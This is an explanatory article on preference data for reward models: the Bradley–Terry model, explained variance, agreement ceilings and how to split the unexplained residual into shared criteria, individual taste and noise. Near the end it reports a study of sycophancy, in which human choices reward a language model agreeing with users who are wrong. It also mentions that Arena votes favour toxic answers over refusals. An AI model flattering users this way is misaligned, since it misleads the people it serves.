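# What Named Quality Attributes Leave Unexplained in Human Preference Data

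## Preference comparisons, attributes and explained variance

Human preference data record people's choices between responses written by AI language models. In each preference comparison, a person called an annotator sees a prompt and two responses to it, and picks the better response. Annotators may be paid workers, experts or ordinary chatbot users. AI companies use these choices to train language models and to rank finished ones. Researchers have also tried to work out what the choices depend on. They score responses on named attributes, which are properties that can be stated in words, such as truthfulness, length or use of lists, and fit a simple model that predicts the choice from those scores. These models do better than guessing but still leave much unexplained. The unexplained part is called the residual, and it is easier to measure its size than to find out what it contains.

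*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on that training method, gives two answers that could serve as a comparison. Both respond to a user who asks how to sleep better. One is a single sentence that recommends keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding late caffeine and keeping the bedroom quiet and dark. The other runs to more than a hundred words, with headings, a numbered list, bullet points and a joke. An annotator would pick one of them. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers usually reduce the reply to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. "Chosen" means only that the annotator judged the answer better than the alternative shown, and both answers may be wrong.

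In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a language model to follow requests, then train a second network, the reward model, to predict which responses people choose. They then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers now use AI-generated judgments for part of this work, though Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Public rankings also use this kind of choice. On the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, visitors vote between the answers of two AI systems. Constantin (2026) writes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major laboratory uses the site's leaderboard.

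### From rewards to probabilities

Both uses rest on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, its reward *r*, and that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site uses the same model to turn votes into a rating for each AI system on its leaderboard.

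A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Developers train it by adjusting the network to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The result is a black-box reward model, which predicts the choice from the full text without explaining it.

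Using the formula does not require believing that human values are a single number, and *From Approximation to Emergence* presents it as a local approximation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the approximation assumes that preferences are transitive, that one scalar reward determines them, that only the reward gap matters, and that choices are independent across pairs, with no annotator effects. These assumptions often fail in practice. The last assumption matters most for the residual. A predicted probability of 62% fits both a population in which every annotator picks A 62% of the time and one in which 62% of annotators always pick A and the rest always pick B. The formula treats these populations alike when there is only one choice per comparison.

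An attribute model keeps the logistic function and replaces the hidden reward gap with a weighted sum of attribute differences:

$$r_A - r_B = w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_k d_k$$

Each *d* is the score of A minus the score of B on one attribute, and each weight *w* comes from fitting the model to many past choices. In this example, A is the long, structured answer about sleep and B is the single sentence. The scores for directness and all the weights below are invented.

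| Attribute | A minus B | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directness, scored 1 to 5 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Length, in hundreds of words | 1.2 − 0.3 = +0.9 | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| Uses lists (1 = yes, 0 = no) | 1 − 0 = +1 | 0.80 | +0.80 |
| Sum | | | +0.50 |

A gap of 0.5 gives σ(0.5) = 0.62, so the model predicts that 62% of choices will go to the structured answer. Removing the lists from A lowers the sum to −0.30, and the model then predicts that 57% will go to the short answer. An attribute contributes nothing, whatever its weight, if the two responses do not differ on it. A dataset whose paired responses never differ in politeness, for example, therefore cannot show whether people care about politeness. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express.

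Movva and colleagues control for the difference in word count when they estimate the effect of any other attribute, because longer answers tend to win and many attributes correlate with length. They also warn that the weights describe correlations, so a large weight on lists does not prove that lists caused anyone's choice. Arena applies the same kind of control to its rankings, calling it style control, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the site's open-source ranking code, extends Bradley–Terry to include contextual features.

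### Accuracy, AUC and explained share

If the annotator picks the short answer, to which the model had given a 38% probability, the size of the model's error depends on the measure.

Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the annotator chose the response the model favoured. The prediction therefore counts as wrong, just as it would if the model had given the structured answer a 99% probability.

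AUC is the probability that, between a random comparison in which the annotator chose A and a random one in which the annotator chose B, the model gave A the higher probability in the first, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of these probabilities, so halving every reward gap would leave it unchanged, even though all the probabilities would move towards 50%.

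The explained share, *V*, is the fraction of the variance in the choices that the model accounts for. Write 1 for a choice of A and 0 for a choice of B. If A wins with overall frequency *P*, the choices have variance *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 when the two sides win equally often. As Gleiss (2025), in *Visualizing a marker's degrees of necessity and of sufficiency*, notes in a medical setting, the explained share of a calibrated model is the variance of its predicted probabilities divided by that figure:

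$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p})}{P(1-P)}$$

Calibrated means that when the model gives A 70%, people choose A 70% of the time.

Now take a calibrated model that is right 70% of the time on a balanced choice, and let every one of its predictions be either 70% or 30%. Each prediction lies 0.2 from the average of 0.5, so the variance is 0.04, and 0.04 / 0.25 = 0.16. The general formula for this case is (2 × accuracy − 1)², here (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16. Other models with the same accuracy explain more, because they are sure of some comparisons and merely guess at others:

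| Predictions of three calibrated models | Accuracy | AUC | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% or 30% | 70% | 0.70 | 16% |
| Spread evenly from 10% to 90% | 70% | 0.77 | 21% |
| Certain in 40% of comparisons, 50% in the rest | 70% | 0.82 | 40% |

At 70% accuracy in a balanced choice, a calibrated model explains between 16% and 40% of the variance. Gleiss proves bounds of this kind for outcomes of any frequency. In real data, too, predictors that classify equally well can explain different amounts of variance. Among 578 Covid-19 patients, age and a set of laboratory values were equally good at separating patients with above-average risk of death from those with below-average risk, but age explained 23% of the variation in deaths and the laboratory values explained 30%.

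The same model can be right 70% of the time and leave 84% of the variance unexplained, although the second description sounds much worse. Explained variance has a practical advantage for studying residuals because researchers can divide variance among several causes, whereas accuracy is hard to divide this way. Its drawback is that models usually cannot reach 100%.

### What counts as a large residual

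A residual of 84% means little until one knows how much any model could have explained. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, make the point with two forecasts. An accuracy of 55% would be a striking success in predicting whether a stock will rise, and a miserable failure in predicting the movement of the Earth. They propose to judge a theory by its completeness, the improvement it achieves over a naive guess divided by the best improvement possible with the same inputs:

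$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error}_{\text{naive}} - \text{error}_{\text{model}}}{\text{error}_{\text{naive}} - \text{error}_{\text{best}}}$$

By this measure, a leading theory of how people value lotteries was 95% complete, even though its mean squared error was 67. The best model tested of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete.

The naive end of the scale is chance, which for a balanced choice means 50% accuracy, an AUC of 0.5 and an explained share of zero. The other end is harder to estimate. Fudenberg and colleagues use the average outcome for each distinct set of inputs, which requires many observations of each set. Preference datasets rarely contain these repeated observations, because almost every comparison involves a new pair of texts.

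Researchers usually use a black-box reward model as a substitute for a direct measure of how predictable preferences are. The model receives everything the annotator read, so whatever it predicts beyond the attribute model follows a pattern that could in principle be explained. Some of this difference comes from attributes missing from the list, and some from listed attributes that combine in ways a weighted sum cannot express. A reward model with more data or a larger network might predict better, so the black box's performance is a lower bound on how predictable preferences are.

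Movva and colleagues report that their attributes achieve 67% of a reward model's gain in AUC over chance. This corresponds to only about four ninths of the variance the reward model explains, if both models are calibrated and their predictions have the same shape but differ in how far they lie from 50%. Under those conditions, AUC gain is proportional to the distance from 50%, and explained variance is proportional to the square of that distance.

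Human inconsistency ultimately limits how much variance a model can explain. If every comparison in a dataset splits annotators 80 to 20, a model that sees only the text can be right at most 80% of the time and can explain at most (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 36% of the variance. The attribute model that explains 16% of the variance therefore explains 44% of what is attainable. The limit depends on the model's input. A model that also receives the annotator's identity might predict who belongs to the 20%, and then only annotators' inconsistency with themselves would limit it.

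Estimating such a ceiling from the same judgments used to test a model can be circular, because the ceiling fits chance features of those judgments. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, computing the ceiling from one and scoring the model on the other. If a model still beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, the paper's rule is to suspect the estimate, a leak of test data or a mismatch in procedure rather than claim superhuman performance. The same caution would suit preference data.

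### What could be in the residual

Back to the annotator who picked the short answer about sleep against the model's 62%. There are at least five possible reasons.

The annotator's choice may have been occasion noise, meaning that the same person would pick the other answer if shown the same pair next week. The task may have been ambiguous, since the prompt doesn't specify whether the user wants a quick tip or a programme, and the instruction to choose the "better" answer doesn't resolve this. The choice may have reflected individual taste, if this annotator reliably dislikes lists that most people like. It may have reflected a shared criterion missing from the list of attributes, such as humour, if most readers found the joke about the brain grating. Or a listed attribute may have been badly measured, for example if directness mattered but the structured answer should have scored 2 instead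 of 4.

A single click is compatible with all five. Separating them takes repeated judgments, by the same annotator and by different ones.

The separation matters because the remedies differ. Noise averages out with enough comparisons, but averaging over differences in taste can leave some people poorly served. If 60% of people want lists and 40% want prose, a reward model trained on the pooled choices learns to score lists slightly higher, and a language model optimized against it may give lists to everyone. Ambiguity calls for a clearer question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. If they disagree only about what the word means, tailoring models to each of them would be a mistake.

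Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a richer noise model, such as Bradley–Terry with separate parameters for each annotator, could account for all such variation. They grant that these models exist, but fitting a parameter for an annotator does not settle whether a developer should discard that person's deviations, rewrite the instructions or respect the difference.

An unnamed criterion that people share is the difficult case, because more data only strengthen its influence. It may be harmless, or even a mark of quality that nobody had listed, but it may also be something developers would immediately reject. Movva and colleagues found that Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content, and a reward model trained on those votes will reward the toxic answer.

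## Separating missing criteria, taste and noise with repeated judgments

Suppose the same attribute model is applied to three datasets that differ only in what causes its errors. In each, it predicts the annotator's choice correctly 70% of the time and assigns 70% probability to every prediction, so it explains 16% of the variance and leaves 84% in the residual.

In the noise dataset, every annotator picks the predicted response with probability 0.7, independently each time. In the taste dataset, 70% of annotators always pick the predicted response and 30% never do. In the missing-criterion dataset, all annotators agree about every pair, but in 30% of pairs they pick the other response because of a criterion missing from the list, such as humour.

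If researchers have only one label per pair and don't know who gave it, they can't tell these datasets apart, however many more labels of the same kind they collect. Annotator identities would reveal the taste dataset imagined here, because the same people contradict the model every time. Real tastes vary from pair to pair, so they are harder to spot. A black-box reward model might detect the humour, but if it detected nothing, the reason could be either noise or a weak reward model.

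Having a second annotator judge each pair identifies the dataset with the missing criterion, because two annotators always agree in that dataset. In the noise and taste datasets, they agree 58% of the time, since they agree only when both follow the prediction (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both go against it (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). Showing the same annotator the same pair again separates noise from taste, because the annotator repeats the earlier choice 58% of the time in the noise dataset and 100% of the time in the taste dataset.

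### Dividing the residual

Real datasets mix these causes, and two agreement rates are enough to estimate how much each contributes. Between-annotator agreement, *A*, is the probability that two annotators choose the same response in the same comparison. Self-agreement, *R*, is the probability that one annotator makes the same choice when shown the same comparison again.

List the two responses in random order. Annotators then choose the first one half the time, so the choices have variance 1/4. For a given comparison, let *p* be the probability that a randomly drawn annotator chooses the response listed first. Two annotators agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*). Because *p* averages 1/2, the mean of *p*(1 − *p*) is 1/4 − Var(*p*), and so

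$$A = 1 - 2\left(\tfrac{1}{4} - \mathrm{Var}(p)\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

Dividing Var(*p*) by the total variance of 1/4 gives 2*A* − 1, which is the share of the variance that annotators have in common and also the correlation between two annotators' choices. A model that sees only the text can explain at most this share. The attribute model explains *V*, which leaves 2*A* − 1 − *V* for unnamed shared criteria.

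The same steps work within one person. If *q* is the probability that a particular annotator chooses the response listed first, then Var(*q*) divided by 1/4 is 2*R* − 1, which covers everything stable in people's choices, shared or personal. Subtracting the shared part leaves 2(*R* − *A*) for individual taste. Whatever remains is occasion noise:

$$1 = V + \underbrace{(2A - 1 - V)}_{\text{unnamed shared criteria}} + \underbrace{2(R - A)}_{\text{individual taste}} + \underbrace{2(1 - R)}_{\text{occasion noise}}$$

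Suppose different annotators agree 70% of the time, annotators repeat their own judgments 80% of the time, and the attribute model explains 25% of the variance. The table compares this mixed case with the imagined datasets.

| Dataset | *A* | *R* | *V* | Unnamed shared criteria | Individual taste | Occasion noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Taste | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.84 | 0 |
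| Missing criterion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed case | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In the mixed case, the residual is 75% of the variance, but a perfect list of attributes would explain only 15 percentage points of it. More than half of the residual comes from people giving different answers when they repeat the same judgment.

The labels on these parts are slightly imprecise. The part for unnamed shared criteria also includes the effects of badly measured attributes and of combinations that a weighted sum misses. Individual taste can concern an attribute already on the list, such as bullet points. Ambiguity in the task has no separate term. It counts as taste if each annotator settles on a personal reading of "better", and as noise if an annotator's reading changes from day to day.

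### What the formula assumes

Annotators have to judge independently. If they discuss the pairs or can see earlier votes, they agree more often, and the extra agreement looks like an unnamed shared criterion. Screen position can have the same effect. If people tend to prefer the response on the left and the interface always puts the same response there, this bias raises *A*. If the interface shuffles the positions at each showing, the bias adds to the noise instead.

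This method also assumes that annotators forget their earlier answers. In the mixed case, if annotators remember and copy their earlier choice in a quarter of the repeats, measured self-agreement rises from 0.80 to 0.85, estimated taste rises from 0.20 to 0.30, and estimated noise falls from 0.40 to 0.30. A long gap between showings reduces this error but can cause the opposite one, because annotators who change their minds in the meantime add to the noise.

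The derivation does not account for ties. An annotator who finds two responses equally good but must choose one will in effect choose at random, which the formula treats as noise. If annotators can answer "tie" and researchers drop those answers, the clearer comparisons remain, so both agreement rates rise and the results no longer describe the whole dataset.

*A*, *R* and *V* must also come from the same mix of comparisons. Many crowdsourcing datasets contain repeated questions as attention checks. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) recommends reusing them to estimate self-agreement, but if they are easier than the other questions, *R* will be too high. *V* should come from comparisons that the model did not see in training. If the model is poorly calibrated, *V* should be 1 minus four times the mean squared error.

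Even when the assumptions hold, small samples give imprecise estimates. With second annotators for 500 comparisons and repeats for another 500, the taste share of 0.20 in the mixed case has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.11. If 2*A* − 1 is well below *V*, something is wrong with the data or the model.

High self-agreement doesn't prove that a preference exists. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a range from stable preferences, through weak ones that people partly construct while answering, to answers that reflect no preference. An annotator with no preference who always picks the longer response to save time will have perfect self-agreement.

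### The same idea in generalizability theory

Psychologists have divided variance in this way for decades under the name generalizability theory. *Identifying Sources of Disagreement* (Bayerl and Paul, 2007) introduced it to researchers who annotate language. The theory estimates a variance component for annotators, items, occasions and any other relevant factor, and for each combination of them. In a crossed design, every annotator judges every item on every occasion, so each component can be estimated separately. In a nested design, annotators see only some of the combinations, so some components can't be separated. A preference dataset with one label per pair is close to the most nested design possible.

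Bayerl and Paul applied the method to published data on phonetic transcription. The level of detail accounted for 34% of the variance in agreement, the type of consonant for 26%, and the transcription teams for 0.4%. Agreement was 89% for broad transcriptions and 64% for narrow ones, so the disagreement came from the task, and retraining the annotators would have been the wrong remedy. The estimates can be noisy, however. Five of the fifteen variance components came out negative, and Bayerl and Paul set them to zero.

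The closest precedent for the taste term comes from research on beauty. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, asked 95 women to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces on a seven-point scale, and to rate them all again a week later. About half the women rated by their own taste and the rest by what they thought others would like. These are the components for the own-taste group:

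| Source of variance | Meaning | Artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Shared taste | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Rater × image | Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Rater | Generous or strict use of the scale | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Error | Occasion noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Session effects make up the remainder, under 2%. The beholder index, as psychologists call it, is private taste divided by the sum of private and shared taste. It is 0.74 for the artworks and 0.36 for the faces. The mixed case above would have an index of 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.40) = 0.33, close to that of the faces. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* states the method's drawback, which is that each rater has to supply at least two sets of ratings.

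Comparing how well raters agree with themselves and with each other can be informative even without the full analysis. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how masculine or feminine an unfamiliar face looked correlated at 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and at 0.79 with other people's, so raters shared nearly all of their stable judgments. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, which suggests that raters also had stable differences. Someone who had measured only the 0.37 might have attributed all the disagreement to careless rating.

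Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, applied generalizability theory to the output of language models. Eight models summarized the emotion of each of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis, and three fluent speakers rated every result from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings. Differences between annotators accounted for 29.1% of the variance, the interaction between sentence and annotator for 22.9%, the sentence alone for 7.3%, and the residual for 32.6%. Interactions involving the model accounted for the remaining 8%.

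These percentages do not carry over to preference comparisons. Annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.86 to 4.35, which explains the large annotator component. When one person compares two responses to the same prompt, that person's generosity, the prompt's difficulty and the person's reaction to the prompt all cancel out. Most of the variance in the emoji study would therefore vanish in a forced choice. Each annotator also rated each result only once, so the residual of 32.6% mixes occasion noise with stable reactions to particular emojis. The estimate of how much people differ is also shaky because it rests on three people, all university-educated and of similar age.

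The study's firmest result concerns how many annotators a ranking needs. Sadab and Sakhawat measure the reliability of the models' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by

$$G = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{sr}^2}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma_{ps}^2}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma_{psr}^2}{n_p n_r}}$$

where *n<sub>r</sub>* is the number of annotators, *n<sub>p</sub>* the number of sentences, σ<sub>s</sub>² the variance between models, and σ<sub>sr</sub>² the variance in how annotators differ about the models. More sentences shrink the last two terms, but only more annotators shrink σ<sub>sr</sub>²/*n<sub>r</sub>*. The study reached *G* = 0.34. Getting to the conventional 0.8 would take 27 annotators, and with three annotators no number of sentences would be enough. A standard test that ignored this found 19 of the 28 differences between models significant. A test that treated the annotators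 as a sample from a larger population found none, and removing one annotator changed the winner in two cases out of three.

### How accurate a model can be

Most papers report accuracy rather than explained variance. Agreement between annotators limits accuracy too, though it gives a range instead of a single number.

A model without information about the annotator is most accurate when it chooses the majority's response in every comparison. If a share *m* of annotators favour that response, the model is right with probability *m*, and two annotators agree with probability *m*² + (1 − *m*)². Since 1 − *m* is at most *m*, *m*² + (1 − *m*)² ≤ *m*² + *m*(1 − *m*) = *m*. The best possible accuracy is therefore at least the agreement rate *A*.

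For the upper end, solving for *m* gives (1 + √(2*a* − 1))/2, where *a* is the agreement on that comparison. The curve bends downwards, so the average of its values cannot exceed its value at the average agreement:

$$A \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

With *A* = 0.63, the limit lies somewhere between 63% and 75.5%. It is 63% if annotators are unanimous on 26% of the comparisons and split evenly on the rest. It is 75.5% if every comparison splits them 75.5 to 24.5. Agreement alone doesn't determine the limit, so 70% accuracy could be below it, with room to improve, or above it and therefore unattainable on such data.

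*Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) recounts how Cover and Hart derived the same bounds for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar example it has seen. With unlimited data, the most similar example to a comparison is practically the same comparison labelled by someone else, so the classifier errs with probability 1 − *A*. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017), a work on internet privacy, uses their lower bound on the error of any classifier, which for two labels is (1 − √(1 − 2*E*))/2, where *E* is the nearest-neighbour error. Substituting 1 − *A* for *E* gives the upper end of the range above.

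The same limits apply to a model given the annotator's identity, with *R* in place of *A*. In the mixed case, the ceiling is between 70% and 81.6% for a model given only the text, and between 80% and 88.7% for one also given the annotator's identity.

A model's accuracy can exceed the agreement between annotators, which people often mistake for the ceiling. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two noisy annotators who followed the same rule and trained a logistic regression on 1,000 of their labels. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.16 between the annotators and about 0.35 between the model and an annotator. With equally common labels, those values correspond to 58% agreement and about 67.5% accuracy. The model's accuracy is within the bounds for *A* = 0.58, which are 58% and 70%.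 It was higher than the annotators' agreement because the model always gave the likelier answer, whereas the annotators sometimes gave the other one. This advantage disappeared when Richie and colleagues based the annotators' choices on a second variable and hid it from the model, provided the variable mattered enough. An attribute model with an incomplete list likewise lacks information that affects annotators' choices.

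### Ceilings from small panels

When each comparison has several votes, a common way to calculate the ceiling directly is leave-one-out, which scores each annotator against the majority of the others. It is easy to include the annotator's own vote in that majority by mistake.

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked panels of five professional designers to compare AI-generated graphic designs, and reported a leave-one-out ceiling of 74.1%. Their formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so each designer's own vote counts toward the majority they are compared with. Random votes would score 68.75% on average. The ceiling can be corrected using the published vote splits, which were 5–0 for 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 for 36.1% and 3–2 for 46.6%.

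| Split | Share of pairs | Larger side ÷ 5 | One designer against the other four | Agreement of two designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average | | 74.1% | 60.2% | 57.6% |
| Average for coin flips | | 68.75% | 50% | 50% |

In a 3–2 split, a designer in the majority is compared with a 2–2 tie among the other four, which counts as half correct, and a designer in the minority is compared with a 3–1 majority for the other option. Real leave-one-out accuracy is therefore 60.2%. With *A* = 0.576, no model could predict a single designer's choice more than 69.5% of the time. A small network that Zhu and colleagues trained on the data was 61.1% accurate, which is well below 74.1% but close to the 60.2% for one designer. This comparison is rough because the network had to predict the majority of all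 five designers, which is a steadier target than one designer's choice or the majority of four.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* uses entropy, a measure in bits of how evenly the annotators divide. Fano's inequality gives the lowest error rate compatible with a given entropy. With only two labels, this bound is exact, so an 80–20 split, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits, gives a minimum error of 20%. The minimum error has to be calculated for each comparison and then averaged. If half the comparisons are unanimous and half split evenly, the true minimum is 25%, but calculating it from the average entropy of 0.5 bits would give 11%.

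The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows the true split. If three people vote at random on a pair, they will be unanimous a quarter of the time, and the average minority share will be 25% when it should be 50%. In GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels with about 3.4 annotators per text, the paper estimated that between 38% and 103% of one classifier's error was irreducible, depending on the method of correcting for small panels. Only a lower bound of about 33% held under every check. The agreement rate *A* is free of this bias, because two votes per comparison estimate it correctly on average. That is a good reason to accept a range for the accuracy limit when panels are small.

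### Trying to do without repeats

None of these ceilings separates taste from noise, and most datasets lack the repeated judgments needed to do so. Gordon and colleagues, who worked mainly on tasks such as spotting toxic comments, offer a method for datasets with repeated judgments and a fallback for those without.

They define an annotator's primary label as the one that person would give most often if asked many times with no memory of earlier answers. If the annotator departs from it with probability *f*, two answers from the same person differ with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*). Setting this equal to 1 − *R* and solving gives

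$$f = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2R - 1}}{2}$$

If people depart from their usual answer at the same rate everywhere, self-agreement of 80% means they do so about 11% of the time. Noise pulls splits towards 50 to 50, so a vote of 70 to 30 corresponds to about 76 to 24 in usual answers. Gordon and colleagues recalculated classifier scores against these usual answers. On a toxicity task where classifiers had reached an AUC of 0.95 against the majority label, even a classifier that always matched the majority would reach only 0.73 against usual answers. Most of the disagreement on that task came from stable differences of opinion.

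The fallback, borrowed from recommender systems, predicts each annotator's label from the labels of people who tend to agree with them, and uses the error rate as an estimate of *f*. On the toxicity data, the estimate was 16% when tested on the labels used to fit the method and 22% on new labels, compared with 12% from actual repeated judgments. The method tends to overestimate *f* because it counts a taste held by only one annotator as noise.

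Zhu and colleagues instead looked for cycles, in which a majority of a panel prefers design X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If all five designers ranked four designs at random, 21% of prompts would contain a cycle. Zhu and colleagues argue that rival factions would raise this rate and that a weak shared ranking with individual noise would lower it. The rate was below 21% on all nine criteria, significantly so on four, so they concluded that there were no factions. But two factions never produce a cycle, because the larger one wins every vote and its ranking is consistent. The taste dataset described at the beginning would therefore pass their test.

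### What single labels leave undetermined

Mathematical results on reward models show that more data does not solve this problem. Single labels may not even show which response people like more on average. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer prose to lists by a reward gap of 2, and 40% prefer lists by a gap of 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, prose wins 88% of the time in the first group and under 1% in the second, or 53% overall. But the average gap, 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8, favours lists. A population in which everyone prefers prose by a gap of 0.125 would produce the same 53%.

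*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least two types of user, nobody can learn the ranking by average reward without information about the annotators. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the distribution of hidden annotator types, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Such a ranking helps because it ties several choices to one person, and repeated judgments do the same. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) explains that repeats reveal how often each user picks a response, and therefore the size of the user's reward gap. The repeats must again be independent of one another.

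Some researchers have tried to build disagreement into the reward model. Instead of one number, the model gives each response a mean reward *r* and a spread *s*, and assumes that rewards follow a bell curve with that mean and spread. The probability of choosing response 1 over response 2 is then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability much as the logistic function does. A large spread should mark a response that divides people. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons cannot pin these numbers down. Adding a constant to every mean changes no probability, which is harmless and also true of Bradley–Terry. Multiplying every mean and every spread by the same number changes no probability either.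 Means of 1 and 0 with spreads of 1 predict a 76% win for response 1, and so do means of 2 and 0 with spreads of 2. Small differences in quality with mild disagreement therefore look exactly like large differences with strong disagreement, even in unlimited data.

Their remedy is to ask about single responses as well as pairs. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, that record whether it clears a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂, roughly "acceptable" and "good". If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the values at which Φ equals the two proportions of yes answers, then

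$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

We can set the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" at 0 and 1. If a response is judged acceptable 84% of the time and good 50% of the time, then *z*₁ is 1 and *z*₂ is 0, so the response has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. If it is judged acceptable only 69% of the time and good still 50%, the mean stays at 1 but the spread doubles to 2. Two anchors are enough because they give two equations for the two unknowns, the mean and the spread.

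The proof requires everyone to apply the same thresholds. Annotators as different as those in the emoji study, whose average ratings were 2.86 and 4.35, would inflate the spread just by being strict or lenient. Existing preference datasets rarely include anchor labels, so Fang and colleagues took the labels for their experiments from other reward models and AI judges. Their method improved predictions on four datasets with divided votes, but the resulting spreads partly reflect the models that supplied the labels. Even with human anchor labels, the spread would combine stable differences between people with each person's inconsistency, and separating the two requires asking the same person twice.

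## Attributes chosen in advance and how well they predict choices

Agreement between annotators limits how much of the variance in their choices a text-only model can explain. How close an attribute model comes to that limit depends on which attributes it uses, how well the responses are scored on them, and how the model combines the scores. Researchers can extract the attributes from the data, but the older method is to list them before looking at the choices.

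### From a list to a prediction

Once researchers have a list of attributes, people or a language model score both responses in every pair on each attribute, or judge which response has more of it. The researchers then fit the attribute model to most of the pairs and test it on the rest, because a model with many attributes can fit chance patterns in the choices used to build it.

Psychologists have studied experts in much the same way since the middle of the twentieth century, using a method called policy capturing. For example, a clinician judges many patients, each described by the same few cues, such as test scores. Regressing the judgments on the cues gives the weights the clinician seems to apply, which may differ from the ones the clinician would report. The cues in these studies are usually given directly, whereas someone has to judge how polite or truthful a chatbot's answer is.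 Policy capturing also tends to fit a separate regression for each expert, while attribute models usually pool all annotators, so their weights may not match any one annotator's.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes two ways to obtain scores from a language model. The quicker method asks the model to rate each item with a whole number from 0 to 5, but the model can apply the scale differently from one item to the next. The slower method uses about 30 pairwise judgments per item. The model judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers keep only the judgments that favor the same item both times. A Bradley–Terry model then converts the wins and losses into scores.

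### The HH-RLHF regression

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used an attribute model in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* to test whether human choices reward sycophancy, which includes agreeing with users when they are wrong. They sampled 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic that Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For that part, crowdworkers chatted with a language model and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn.

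They asked the language model Claude 2 to suggest features and merged those with similar meanings. The paper's text gives the number of features as 23, but its list of questions has 24. The features include truthful, relevant, concise, empathetic, funny and authoritative. For each feature, GPT-4 read the conversation and both replies and judged which reply had more of it or whether they were equal. They coded these answers as +1, −1 or 0, so a slightly politer reply and a much politer one received the same score.

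The regression was Bayesian, so it started with a prior distribution over the weights and updated it with the data. The prior was narrow and centred on zero. It treated each feature as equally likely to help or hurt, and a weight moved far from zero only if the data supported it.

Using two dozen named features, the model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. That is about as accurate as a black-box reward model with 52 billion parameters, which read the full text and had reached about 72% on the same dataset.

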